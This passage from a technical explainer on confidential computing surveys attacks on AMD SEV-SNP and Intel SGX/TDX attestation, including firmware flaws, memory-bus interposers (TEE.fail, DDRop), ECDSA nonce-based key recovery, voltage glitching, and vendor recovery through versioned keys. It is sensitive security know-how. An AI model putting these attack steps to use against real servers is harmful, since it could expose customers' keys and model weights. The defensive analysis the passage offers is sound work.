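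| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% | Debugging, false measurement | Acknowledgement (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% | Debugging, inserted code, biased random numbers | Advisory (CVE-2025-54509) |

### EntrySign and StackWarp

The instruction that changes the RMP is safe only because microcode restricts it, and microcode is software that AMD can update. A main core accepts updates that carry AMD's signature. EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), which Google researchers published in 2025, exploited a weakness in that check. As is usual, AMD signs a hash of the microcode rather than the microcode itself. The hash function was weak, so an attacker could write different microcode with a hash that AMD had already signed, and the processor would load it.

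EntrySign led to the same kind of failure by letting an attacker replace some of the code that enforces the rules. The microcode version number in an attestation report then proves nothing about the code. In the four ETH attacks, by contrast, AMD's code ran unmodified but worked from false data or over a misconfigured interconnect.

StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) leaves the report true but lets an attacker interfere with a running program. A program keeps temporary data, including the places it should return to after each function, in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the stack's current end. AMD's cores contain a circuit, the stack engine, that helps manage this register. *StackWarp* (2026), a paper listed by the German research centre CISPA, describes a software attack that uses the stack engine to change the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual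 machine. The program can then read the wrong data or continue at the wrong place.

Better checks on the security processor's records would have prevented most of what the ETH researchers did, but they would not help against StackWarp, which leaves those records accurate.

### Untrusted settings beneath a trusted processor

In the three interconnect attacks, the security processor depends on hardware settings that the host can change. Only the maker of a motherboard knows what the board connects, so someone outside AMD has to describe the board to the processor. AMD therefore lets the untrusted firmware do this and has the security processor inspect the result before it enables SEV-SNP.

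According to Schlüter and Shinde's work on RMPocalypse, the security processor confirms that the main cores are in their normal mode, that the boundaries between memory and devices are locked and identical on every core, and that memory encryption is on. It also builds its own map of the address space to make sure that the RMP lies in real memory. But it did not check that the device routes were locked, and the map is of little use if those routes can change after it is built.

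RMPocalypse fits this account less well because the missing barrier was a fault in AMD's own design, not a hypervisor misconfiguration. As in the other cases, though, the root of trust operates as if the host can't interfere at a moment when it still can.

The security processor's high privilege makes these mistakes more damaging. Giersfeld and colleagues say one cause of BreakFAST is that the processor uses full privilege even for routine work on the hypervisor's behalf. They argue for changing the architecture as well as fixing individual flaws. An integrity check on the guest context page would be another such change. It would prevent random changes to the encrypted page from turning on debugging, though it would not repair the RMP. To stop an attacker from pasting in an old measurement, the check would also have to tie each record to one virtual machine and one point in time.

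The attacks may not work on other vendors' hardware. In their web summary *Staleus* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde write that the attack does not affect Intel TDX or Arm CCA, because neither relies on a separate security processor like AMD's. It is less certain whether Fabricked carries over. Intel also treats motherboard firmware as untrusted, and uses signed modules and microcode-like code on the main cores to check what the firmware has done. Schlüter and colleagues could not test these checks because Intel has not documented them.

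### How much the patches settle

In AMD's defense, where fixes have appeared, they came before any known exploitation of the flaws. Patching helps more here than it would with a stolen key, because the false reports stop once new firmware fixes the flaw. After the Fabricked fix, AMD also raised the version number in attestation reports, so a relying party can require the new number.

The patches cannot undo any earlier attacks. Milan, the Zen 3 processor, went on sale in March 2021, and AMD learned of RMPocalypse in February 2025. Anyone who relied on a report from a vulnerable machine before the fix cannot tell whether it was true, because a false report would have looked the same. If someone copied model weights before the fix, an update cannot retrieve them.

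Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD heard about Fabricked in August 2025 and dated its first fixes to November, but the researchers disclosed the flaw only in April 2026. Such delays ordinarily protect users while companies install updates. In confidential computing, however, Schlüter and colleagues point out that the cloud companies that must install the update are also the suspected attackers, and they have to hear of the flaw before their customers do.

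There is little reason to think the list is complete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29939* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records another flaw that allowed a privileged attacker to write to the RMP during initialisation. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-29952* describes an initialisation error in AMD's SEV firmware that let a host administrator corrupt memory covered by the RMP. So many flaws may have come to light partly because researchers were looking for them, since one group found four and each helped it look for the next. Even so, a relying party would be unwise to treat fully updated firmware as proof that the host can no longer mislead the security processor.

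### Source code, closed firmware and audits

Outsiders found the ETH flaws with the help of code that AMD had published. In 2023 AMD released source code for the SEV firmware of its Zen 4 processors. It is also replacing the closed part of its motherboard start-up code with an open version called openSIL. The Fabricked researchers learned from a comment in openSIL that the interconnect's registers had a lock. The BreakFAST researchers used the same code to find the movable components. For Staleus, openSIL named a group of settings without defining them, and the researchers found the definitions in Linux files for an AMD graphics processor from 2017.

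AMD has published only part of the code, though. The security processor's operating system remains closed, and by the time Schlüter and Shinde studied the SEV firmware for RMPocalypse, AMD had updated it 19 times since the published version. Reading the code would not have been enough in that case anyway, because it described a barrier in the main cores, and only an experiment showed that the barrier was missing.

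AMD's security bulletins give outsiders less information. Shen and Qin found that the bulletins provide no usable technical detail for most of the flaws they list. The public description of CVE-2025-29939 is nearly identical to AMD's description of RMPocalypse, and a customer can't tell from it whether the flaw is a separate mistake or a remnant of the old one.

Commissioned or cooperative audits can go deeper than this. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), from two of Google's security teams, reviewed AMD's security processor and reported problems ranging from faulty cryptographic code to what they called an RMP degradation attack. They also found that the firmware accepted device-memory pages whose meaning could change. Schlüter and colleagues credit Google's review with first proposing the attack that enables debugging through the guest context page, and they could still carry it out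 in 2025. The vendor decides how to deal with the weaknesses an audit finds, and customers seldom see how it reached that decision.

This history makes it hard to compare vendors by counting their published flaws. AMD's count is higher partly because researchers could start from its code and documentation. The ETH group considered Intel first but gave up because the relevant mechanisms were proprietary. Google's reviewers examined whether malicious motherboard firmware could undermine Intel TDX and found no weakness, but according to Schlüter and colleagues, they complained that the lack of specifications and source code made the evaluation difficult.

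## Extracting keys through the memory bus

The software attacks of 2025 and 2026 made AMD's security processor sign false reports, but its signing key stayed inside the chip. An attacker with access to the hardware can do more. A server processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, which it reads and writes over a set of wires called the memory bus. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, can record or alter the data that passes between them.

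TEEs encrypt traffic on the memory bus. The attacks described here exploited the lack of certain guarantees in current servers' memory encryption, without breaking the cipher. One team recorded the traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and extracted the key that Intel's attestation chain depends on. Another team obtained a false report from an Intel server by altering the traffic, without extracting any key.

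### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a program stores the number of password attempts a user has left. *Confidentiality* means someone who reads the memory module cannot learn the number. *Integrity* means nobody can alter the stored number without the processor detecting the change. *Freshness* means the processor always reads the number written last, so an attacker can't save a copy when three attempts remain and put it back when none are left.

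A design can provide one of these guarantees without the others. Encryption by itself provides only confidentiality. If an attacker flips a bit in an encrypted block, the block decrypts to random-looking data and the processor uses it anyway. To add integrity, the processor can store a message authentication code (MAC) with each block, a short check value that nobody can compute without a secret key. The processor can then detect an altered block because it no longer matches its MAC. However, an attacker can save an old block with its MAC and restore both later, and they will still match. Freshness requires a record of the latest version in a place the attacker cannot reach, which in practice means inside the processor.

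Intel's first SGX processors provided all three guarantees, as *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) explains. Each time the processor wrote a block, it encrypted the block using its address and a new 56-bit counter value, so the same data never produced the same ciphertext twice. A MAC covered the ciphertext and the counter value. The processor had no room for all the counters, so it kept them in main memory under a tree of further checks, in which each level authenticated the level below. Only the root stayed on the chip. To pass off an old block as current, an attacker would have had to restore the old values of its counter, every check above it and the root, which no device on the bus could reach.

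Every access to protected memory involved checks along the path from the block to the root, and the tree and the MACs added roughly 25% to the memory a program needed. Because of this overhead, the protected area stayed small. Wilke gives a limit of 256 megabytes for all the enclaves on a machine, and Chuang and colleagues put the maximum at 512.

Cloud customers wanted far more protected memory. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel's engineers had two ways to extend the scheme. They could store more counters on the chip, which would enlarge the protected area only in proportion, or they could add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies the area by eight. Going from 512 megabytes to the terabyte that servers now support takes four more levels, because the area must grow by a factor of 2,048 and three levels would multiply it by only 512. Each level can require another access to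 main memory.

Intel dropped the tree instead when it brought SGX to its larger servers in 2021. Its server processors, like AMD's, now encrypt each 16-byte block on its own, which adds only a small delay. This is enough against an attacker who sees the memory only once, but an attacker with an interposer can take any number of snapshots. A cold boot attack, for example, gives the attacker one snapshot, by chilling a memory module so that it retains its contents and then reading it in another computer.

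### What deterministic encryption reveals

Server TEEs use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends on three inputs and nothing else:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *m*)

Here *K* is the key, *a* is the physical address and *m* is the 16 bytes of data. On AMD's processors, the function is

*C* = AES*ₖ*(*m* ⊕ *T*(*a*)) ⊕ *T*(*a*)

where AES*ₖ* is the cipher AES under the key *K*, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and *T*(*a*) is a secret value that the processor computes from the address and a random number chosen at start-up. Intel's mode, AES-XTS, follows the same principle. Because of *T*(*a*), the same data looks different at two different addresses. But *K* and *T*(*a*) stay the same while a program runs, so whenever the program writes the same data to the same address, the same ciphertext appears on the bus.

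A program might copy the bits of a secret four-bit number, one after another, to the same place in memory while an observer records the ciphertexts A, B, B, A. The secret must be 0110 or 1001, so the observer has reduced sixteen possibilities to two without decrypting anything. If the observer also knows that A stands for 0, because the program wrote a known zero there earlier, the secret is 0110.

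A list of ciphertexts with known meanings is called a dictionary. Wilke recounts how Li and colleagues built one in 2021 without special hardware, since the hypervisor on AMD machines could read customers' ciphertexts at the time. When a confidential virtual machine pauses, the processor saves its registers at a fixed address. The machine's start-up code is usually public, so the researchers knew what one register contained at certain pauses, and they collected the ciphertexts for every value from 0 to 128. They then ran OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, which returned small pieces of a private key in the same register, and they identified each piece by looking up its ciphertext in the dictionary.

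Constant-time code, the usual defence against side channels, does not prevent this. It performs the same steps and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is, but the values it writes can still depend on the secret. One common routine swaps two values or leaves them in place, depending on a secret bit, and writes to both locations either way. If the values differ, a change in the ciphertexts shows that the routine swapped them.

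Dictionaries only work for data with few possible values, such as a register holding a few bits of a key. A random 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to collect. Reading a language model's weights directly from the bus should also be impractical, because each block holds eight weights in the common 16-bit format. An attacker would do better to look for the keys that protect the weights.

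### From a repeated ciphertext to a private key

Signing keys are especially vulnerable because of how ECDSA (Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), a common signature scheme, uses random numbers. Its calculations are modulo *n*, meaning that each result is divided by a fixed prime number *n* and only the remainder is kept. The signer has a private key *d* and wants to sign a message with hash *h*.

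1. The signer picks a random number *k*, for this signature only.
2. The signer adds a fixed, public point *G* on an elliptic curve to itself until there are *k* copies in the sum. The first coordinate of the resulting point, modulo *n*, is *r*.
3. The signer computes *s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*)/*k* mod *n*.

The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who has the message can compute *h*, so the only unknowns in the last equation are *k* and *d*. One equation cannot determine both. But if *k* leaks, the equation can be solved for the private key:

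*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*

If *n* = 19, *r* = 5, *h* = 4, *k* = 3 and *s* = 13, then *s*·*k* is 39, and subtracting *h* leaves 35, which is 16 modulo 19. Dividing by 5 modulo 19 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 5 × 4 = 20, which is 1 modulo 19. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 64, which is 7 modulo 19, so *d* = 7. To check this, *h* + *r*·*d* is 4 + 35 = 39, which is 1 modulo 19. Dividing 1 by 3 gives 13, the value of *s*, because 3 × 13 = 39 is also 1 modulo 19.

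In real use, *n* typically has 256 bits or more, so nobody can guess *k*. But an attacker who knows the *k* used in a single signature can still recover *d* with the same simple calculation, and then sign anything.

The leak occurs in step 2. A program cannot add *G* to itself one copy at a time when *k* has 256 bits, so it processes *k* in short pieces called windows. With four-bit windows, the program first computes a table of 16 multiples of *G*. It then fetches the table entry for each of the 64 windows of *k* and adds it to a running total. Each fetched entry has only 16 possible values, few enough to list in a dictionary.

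Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries. They recorded the ciphertext of each entry the program fetched and matched it against the dictionary to recover *k* window by window. They needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an Intel key.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

Until recently, attacks on the memory bus seemed too expensive for most attackers. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the traffic of SGX enclaves with a setup that later researchers estimated to cost around $170,000. The addresses on the bus were unencrypted, so the recordings showed which parts of memory an enclave was using and when. Even the old SGX design, with its tree of counters, hid the data but not this pattern.

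**BadRAM**, published in December 2024, cost about $10 and used no interposer. Every memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size and speed to the server at start-up. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) used brief access to the module to rewrite this chip so that it reported twice the module's actual size. The processor then used an extra address bit that the module ignored, so every memory location had two addresses, known as aliases.

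On AMD's servers, the Reverse Map Table protected one of the two addresses, but the hypervisor could write through the other. The researchers used this to alter the table itself. They also replaced a modified virtual machine's measurement with that of an approved one, so the modified machine passed attestation. The attack worked with DDR4 and DDR5, the two most recent generations of server memory. According to Wilke, some manufacturers had left the chip on their modules unlocked, so an attacker might not need physical access.

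BadRAM did much less damage on Intel's hardware. On the old SGX processors, it let an attacker see which locations an enclave wrote to, but the integrity tree detected any tampering. Intel's newer SGX and TDX servers already checked for aliases at start-up, and AMD added a similar check in response to BadRAM.

In **WireTap** (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed an interposer on a DDR4 server and passively recorded the encrypted memory of SGX enclaves. According to Intel, they compiled a dictionary from data with few possible values, and attackers could use the method to obtain SGX attestation keys. Alias checks could not detect the attack because it creates no aliases and changes nothing in memory.

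**Battering RAM**, another 2025 attack on DDR4, changes the signals on the bus. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros that redirects memory accesses while the server runs. The interposer can behave normally during start-up and create aliases after the processor has finished checking for them. KU Leuven says the attack works on Intel and AMD servers despite the fixes both companies made after BadRAM.

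Intel confirms that Battering RAM let the researchers read and write SGX memory at will. They could read it partly because the processor, as Johnson and colleagues note, encrypts all enclaves with the same key and relies on access rules to separate them. An attacker's enclave that reaches another enclave's memory through an alias can therefore obtain the decrypted data. On AMD's processors, where each virtual machine has its own key, the same access would produce random-looking data, though an attacker could still restore old ciphertext.

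### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. In TEE.fail, reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's method to DDR5, and so to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. They built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with outdated, second-hand laboratory instruments, which could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so they had to slow the memory down.

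With the interposer, the researchers could record only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, with 16 channels between them. The researchers also controlled the host's software, so after working out how the server distributes addresses among the modules, they changed the operating system to place the relevant part of the enclave's memory on the channel they were recording.

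When a processor reads recently used data from its cache, nothing crosses the memory bus. TEE.fail therefore forces the server to empty its cache at the right moments, and it interrupts the enclave repeatedly to match the recorded traffic to individual steps of the calculation. The attack therefore requires control of the hypervisor or operating system as well as access to the hardware. A cloud company has both, but a thief who breaks into a data centre would have only access to the hardware.

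The researchers targeted Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave. They made it sign data, recovered the signing nonce *k* from the recorded ciphertexts, and used it to calculate the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of a fully updated server, which let them forge SGX and TDX reports.

Chuang and colleagues also tried the forged reports on BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and uses TDX to keep its operators from exploiting the data they process. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets from the system and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection. In another test, forged TDX reports helped them pass off work done outside a TEE as work done under NVIDIA's GPU protection.

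Intel could rewrite its own enclaves so that they no longer reveal *k*, but other programs on the same server would remain exposed, as the attack on the Secret network's enclave showed.

### Why AMD's attestation key does not leak in the same way

On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted OpenSSL's signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, not keys from AMD's attestation chain.

Intel's certification enclave can send the table entries and other intermediate results over the bus while it calculates a signature. AMD's security processor can do the calculation without sending them to main memory, so someone recording bus traffic would find nothing to match against a dictionary.

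This protects AMD's key against observation, but BadRAM produced a false report without the key.

Customers' own keys are exposed on both companies' hardware. On the rented AI server, an attacker who extracted the private key for the program's encrypted connection could take over that connection after the developer had checked an accurate report. The developer would then send the attacker the key to the model weights. Unlike forgery with a stolen PCK, this attack requires an interposer on the rented server itself.

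### DDRop

DDR5 organises commands on the memory bus differently from DDR4, so redirecting addresses as Battering RAM does is impractical. TEE.fail could only read DDR5 memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that tampers with DDR5 memory by preventing the processor from updating its contents.

Memory modules check each command for transmission errors. If a module finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. DDRop introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the alert. The module keeps its old data, but the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. When the processor next reads that location, the old data decrypts correctly. In the password example, the program would reduce the number of remaining attempts from three to two, but the memory would still hold three.

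The parts for one interposer cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or development. The interposer runs at the full speed of the memory, so it does not cause a slowdown that might reveal TEE.fail. The attacker needs to visit the server once to install it and can do the rest with software, provided they also control the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used the missing writes to take control of a page table, the list that determines which physical memory a virtual machine can use. Trusted Intel firmware manages this table and encrypts it with the virtual machine's key.

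1. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine and prepares data at a chosen address that would make a valid page table.
2. The hypervisor asks Intel's firmware to set up a new page table at the same address.
3. The firmware writes empty entries there, but DDRop drops the writes.
4. The attacker's data remains in place and decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it as the page table.

The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any physical address in the server, including the memory where TDX stores its records. The researchers report that this works every time.

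They used it in two ways. First, they attacked someone else's virtual machine by corrupting the record that contains its debug setting, much as the ETH Zurich group did on AMD's processors. This record has a different key, so each attempt again has a 50% chance of turning debugging on.

The researchers also forged a report for their own virtual machine. The machine's records use the same key as the page table the researchers controlled, which let them replace the launch measurement with one from an approved program. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report with the false measurement. Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker never learns an attestation key and cannot forge reports away from the server.

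The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Earlier work had only read data from such systems. DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP and Intel's server version of SGX, but the result for AMD is narrower. The researchers say they can make protected virtual machines on AMD's servers use old data, but they claim to have forged attestation only for TDX.

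### Which remedy stops which attack

Intel and AMD have introduced several protections, mostly in response to attacks by host software.

| Protection | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alias check at start-up (Intel and AMD) | BadRAM | WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop |
| Ciphertext hiding (AMD, Zen 5) | Dictionaries compiled by the hypervisor | TEE.fail |
| Logical integrity (Intel TDX, default) | Tampering by host software | TEE.fail, DDRop |
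| Cryptographic integrity (Intel, optional) | Alias attacks; DDRop's attack on another customer's virtual machine | TEE.fail; DDRop's forged measurement |

The firmware checks for aliases only once, before any customer's program runs. This catches a memory module that misreports its size, because the module has to do so from the start, but an interposer can evade the check by creating aliases afterward.

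**Ciphertext hiding.** AMD first responded to the dictionary attacks of Li and colleagues by combining a virtual machine's saved registers with a random value before encrypting them, so that the same registers produced a different ciphertext at each pause. Li and colleagues soon found similar leaks in the Linux kernel and in cryptographic libraries, at addresses that AMD could not know in advance. Ciphertext hiding is a more general solution because it prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. However, an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the memory bus, and the encryption is still deterministic. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

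**Logical integrity.** Intel uses a spare error-correction bit to mark each 64-byte block that belongs to a confidential virtual machine. If ordinary software writes to the block, the hardware clears the mark, and the virtual machine can no longer use the altered data. The mark doesn't record when the block was last written. When DDRop drops a write, the old data keeps its mark, so the hardware still accepts it.

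**Cryptographic integrity** adds a 28-bit MAC to each block. A random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being right, and the processor permanently disables a memory location after a failed check, so the attacker can't keep guessing. Data written with one virtual machine's key fails the check when another virtual machine reads it, so DDRop can no longer turn on debugging in someone else's virtual machine.

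But the MAC is stored in the memory module with the data it protects. If DDRop drops a write, the old block and the old MAC both remain, and they match. The attacker can still take over the page table of their own virtual machine and forge its measurement. The mode doesn't protect a relying party from this attack, because the forged report shows the measurement the relying party expects. It doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because recording the bus doesn't change the data the MAC checks.

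Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against alias attacks such as Battering RAM. But it offers the mode only on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, and the researchers attacked third-generation servers. The newer processors use DDR5, which already makes Battering RAM's method impractical. DDRop is now probably the best reason for owners of these processors to turn the mode on.

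Programmers can also protect their own software by combining secret values with fresh random numbers before writing them to memory. Wilke describes tools that find vulnerable code or add this kind of protection automatically. This protection is realistic for a cryptographic library, but a confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system, and one unprotected routine may be enough to expose a key. The protection also does not help against an attacker who restores old data.

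A complete repair would require different hardware, and De Meulemeester and Wilke see two possibilities. One is to return to strong cryptographic protection, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all given up for large memories. Academic researchers have proposed more efficient integrity trees, but no manufacturer has adopted them. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, where an interposer would be much harder to attach, but this limits how much memory a server can have and makes it difficult to add more later.

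A design with less overhead than an integrity tree could stop TEE.fail but not DDRop. If the processor used a new counter value each time it encrypted a block, and stored that value with the block, repeated data would no longer produce repeated ciphertexts, and a dictionary of known ciphertexts would be useless. But an attacker who dropped a write would leave both the old data and its old counter in memory, so detecting stale data would still require a record inside the processor. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot alter the memory encryption engine, so neither the counters nor a tree could be added to servers already in use.

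## What can be repaired after a compromise

Intel and AMD cannot change the memory encryption hardware in servers they have already sold, but they can replace firmware, microcode, certificates and attestation keys. In a process called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, the vendor patches a flaw in the TCB and issues new keys or certificates so that relying parties can tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

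The cloud company that has to install the firmware update may be the suspected attacker and may prefer to keep the old version. Recovery therefore has to produce evidence that the customer can check remotely.

### From patch to policy

A full recovery has five steps.

1. The vendor writes corrected firmware or microcode, and the machine's operator installs it.
2. The vendor raises the component's security version number, a counter that goes up when a fix closes a security hole.
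3. The patched machine obtains new attestation keys tied to the new number, and the vendor certifies them. Old firmware must have no way of obtaining these keys.
4. Relying parties change their policy and refuse reports below the new number.
5. The vendor revokes the certificates of any keys it knows to be stolen.

The new keys matter most. If patched and unpatched machines signed with the same key, an attacker who had stolen it under the old firmware could forge a report with the new version number, and the report would pass the relying party's new policy.

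For the fourth step, relying parties need to know which minimum numbers to require. AMD (2023) listed them for its Milan server processors in a bulletin: 9 for the SEV firmware, 3 for the bootloader, and 169 or 47 for the microcode, depending on the chip revision. A developer can copy these into the software that checks reports. AMD also repaired EntrySign, the flaw that let attackers load their own microcode, through an update that can be checked this way. It released new microcode, along with new SEV firmware on some platforms, and says a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix through the attestation report.

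Some fixes don't change the version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that the company considers outside its threat model but fixed in November and December 2025. A bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. On Milan, the bootloader's version number stayed the same, so a relying party that checks only version numbers will miss the difference. The bit is also weaker evidence than a version number. If none of the other version numbers changed either, patched and unpatched Milan servers derive the same attestation key, and someone who took that key from an unpatched server could set the bit in a forged report.

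AMD's bulletins now have separate columns for each flaw's corrected firmware, its "mitigation bit" if there is one, and the version numbers to require. The bulletin that AMD (2026) published in May includes new Milan firmware for one of the two BreakFAST flaws.

### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Intel has had to renew attestation keys more than once. Modern processors start work on an instruction before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to run it. Foreshadow, an attack disclosed in 2018, exploited this to read the memory of SGX enclaves through the processor's fastest cache. Researchers used it to steal the key that signs attestation reports from Intel's Quoting Enclave. To protect owners' privacy, Intel's signature scheme at the time hid which processor in a large group had signed a report, so one stolen key cast doubt on every report from the group.

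Intel released new microcode and gave patched machines new attestation keys. In 2020 SGAxe used a different leak from the processor's caches to extract attestation keys from machines that Intel still rated as fully updated. Intel again released new microcode and issued new keys to patched machines.

Intel could recover from both attacks because they reached keys that it can replace. The processor derives new keys from secrets in its fuses, and those secrets never pass through an enclave's memory. Intel could also close the leaks with microcode. TEE.fail, the 2025 attack through the memory bus, is harder to repair. Intel can certify a new key for the server, but an attacker with the same equipment can try to extract that one too.

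### Status labels and grace periods

For each processor model, Intel publishes a table of firmware levels and their statuses. Verification software looks up the machine's level in this table, so relying parties don't have to interpret version numbers themselves.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every security update that Intel currently requires |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is current, but the program inside the TEE must contain its own defence against a known flaw |
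| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a setting may leave the machine exposed |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a required security update |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers the platform trustworthy |

The relying party decides what to do with the answer. Intel's label is advice, and software can be written to accept OutOfDate machines.

The label also lags behind disclosure, because Intel usually gives operators time to install the fix before downgrading unpatched machines. The fix often comes as new start-up firmware, which the motherboard maker has to test first. ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed data from SGX enclaves, became public in August 2022, but the announced date for enforcing the patch was March or April 2023. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after disclosure.

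During the months of the grace period, competent attackers knew about the flaw, and a relying party could not tell from a machine's label whether it had been patched. A grace period keeps services running but accepts a risk to the people whose data they hold.

The grace period never ends for some products. CyberLink's PowerDVD plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC and uses SGX to keep the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a site by security researchers, CyberLink could not realistically require customers to update their start-up firmware, so the program accepts out-of-date machines. Attackers can therefore still exploit most of the SGX flaws of recent years against it. The researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine and extracted its attestation keys.

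A developer who rents a server for a language model has less reason to be lenient, because the cloud company employs people to update its servers and a single theft of the weights is a permanent loss. The developer can set minimum version numbers on the day a flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel to change the label. It can then withhold the key to the weights until the server meets them, which causes some downtime.

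### AMD's fixed key

The first generation of AMD's SEV shows what happens without versioned keys. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) exploited a flaw in how the security processor in AMD's Naples server processors checked firmware signatures. AMD had already released a fix for the flaw, which they used to load modified firmware and extract the attestation keys of three processors.

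The fix didn't help, for two reasons. Naples accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could reinstall the vulnerable version. And the attestation key, the Chip Endorsement Key, came straight from the secret in the fuses:

*CEK* = KDF(*R*)

Here *R* is the root secret and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into another. The formula does not include a version number, so the key stayed the same for the life of the chip. A key stolen under old firmware remained valid under new firmware, and customers could not tell which firmware had produced a signature. Customers could demand a minimum version, but the firmware enforced that rule, and an attacker who had replaced the firmware could make it report any version.

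Patched servers were also exposed, because cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers. With SEV, the first server's security processor checks that the second's is genuine, then encrypts the virtual machine's memory for it. Someone with a key from any Naples chip could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory of a virtual machine that had been running on a fully patched server. The customer's policy had to permit migration, but Buhren and colleagues expected most would, since migration is useful when a server fails or fills up.

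AMD's one remaining remedy was to change a fuse setting so that Naples stopped accepting firmware signed with the old signing key. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. The change would have been only a partial repair, because keys already stolen would still have worked.

They proposed to make the attestation key depend on the firmware instead. The fixed start-up code would combine the root secret with the version of the next program and pass on only the result. That program would do the same for the SEV firmware, so each firmware version would have its own key. They also suggested that AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws.

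### A one-way chain of keys

SEV-SNP ties its attestation key to firmware versions, though by a different construction. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. The root secret itself belongs to version 255, and each lower version gets the hash of the secret above it:

*S*₂₅₅ = *R*

*S*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*S*ᵥ)

The secret for version *v* is the root secret hashed 255 − *v* times, so the secret for version 3, *S*₃, is the root secret hashed 252 times. Anyone who has *S*₃ can hash it once to get *S*₂, and keep hashing to get *S*₁ and *S*₀. To get *S*₄, they would need to find the value whose hash is *S*₃, which a good hash function makes infeasible. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore forge reports for versions 0 to 3. Once the vendor fixes the flaw in version 4 and relying parties require that version, they will reject any report forged with the stolen secret.

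The BootROM reads the version number from the bootloader's header, computes the hashes and erases the secrets for higher versions. According to Shen and Qin, the bootloader receives a separate hash of *S*₃ rather than *S*₃ itself. That hash yields the current key. The bootloader also receives *S*₂, from which it can compute the keys for older versions.

AMD wants new firmware to be able to compute old keys because an operator can, for compatibility, have a server report a lower version than the one it runs, and the server then needs the key for that version. The firmware does not let the server report a higher version. In the 2019 proposal, an older version's secret could not be computed from a newer one's, so new firmware could not have signed as an older version.

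The SEV firmware and the microcode each have their own chain. The value that the bootloader receives becomes the top of the next chain. A compromise of bootloader version 3 therefore gives the attacker the keys for every SEV firmware and microcode version combined with that bootloader, including versions that AMD has not yet written. Raising the minimum SEV firmware version does not help, so the relying party has to raise the minimum bootloader version. This is presumably one reason why AMD's bulletins give a separate number for each component.

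Repair depends on the root secret staying in the BootROM and the version number in the firmware header being correct. Only AMD's signature authenticates that number. If attackers can get the BootROM to accept their own firmware, they can label it version 255, and the BootROM will hash the root secret zero times.

### Reaching the root secret with a voltage glitch

A processor that briefly receives too little power can make mistakes, such as skipping an instruction or getting a comparison wrong. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) lowered the voltage of AMD's security processor while the BootROM was checking the public key used to verify firmware. When the timing was right, the BootROM accepted the researchers' key instead of AMD's. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation that supported SEV at the time, and used a microcontroller that cost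 about $30 and a $12 flash programmer.

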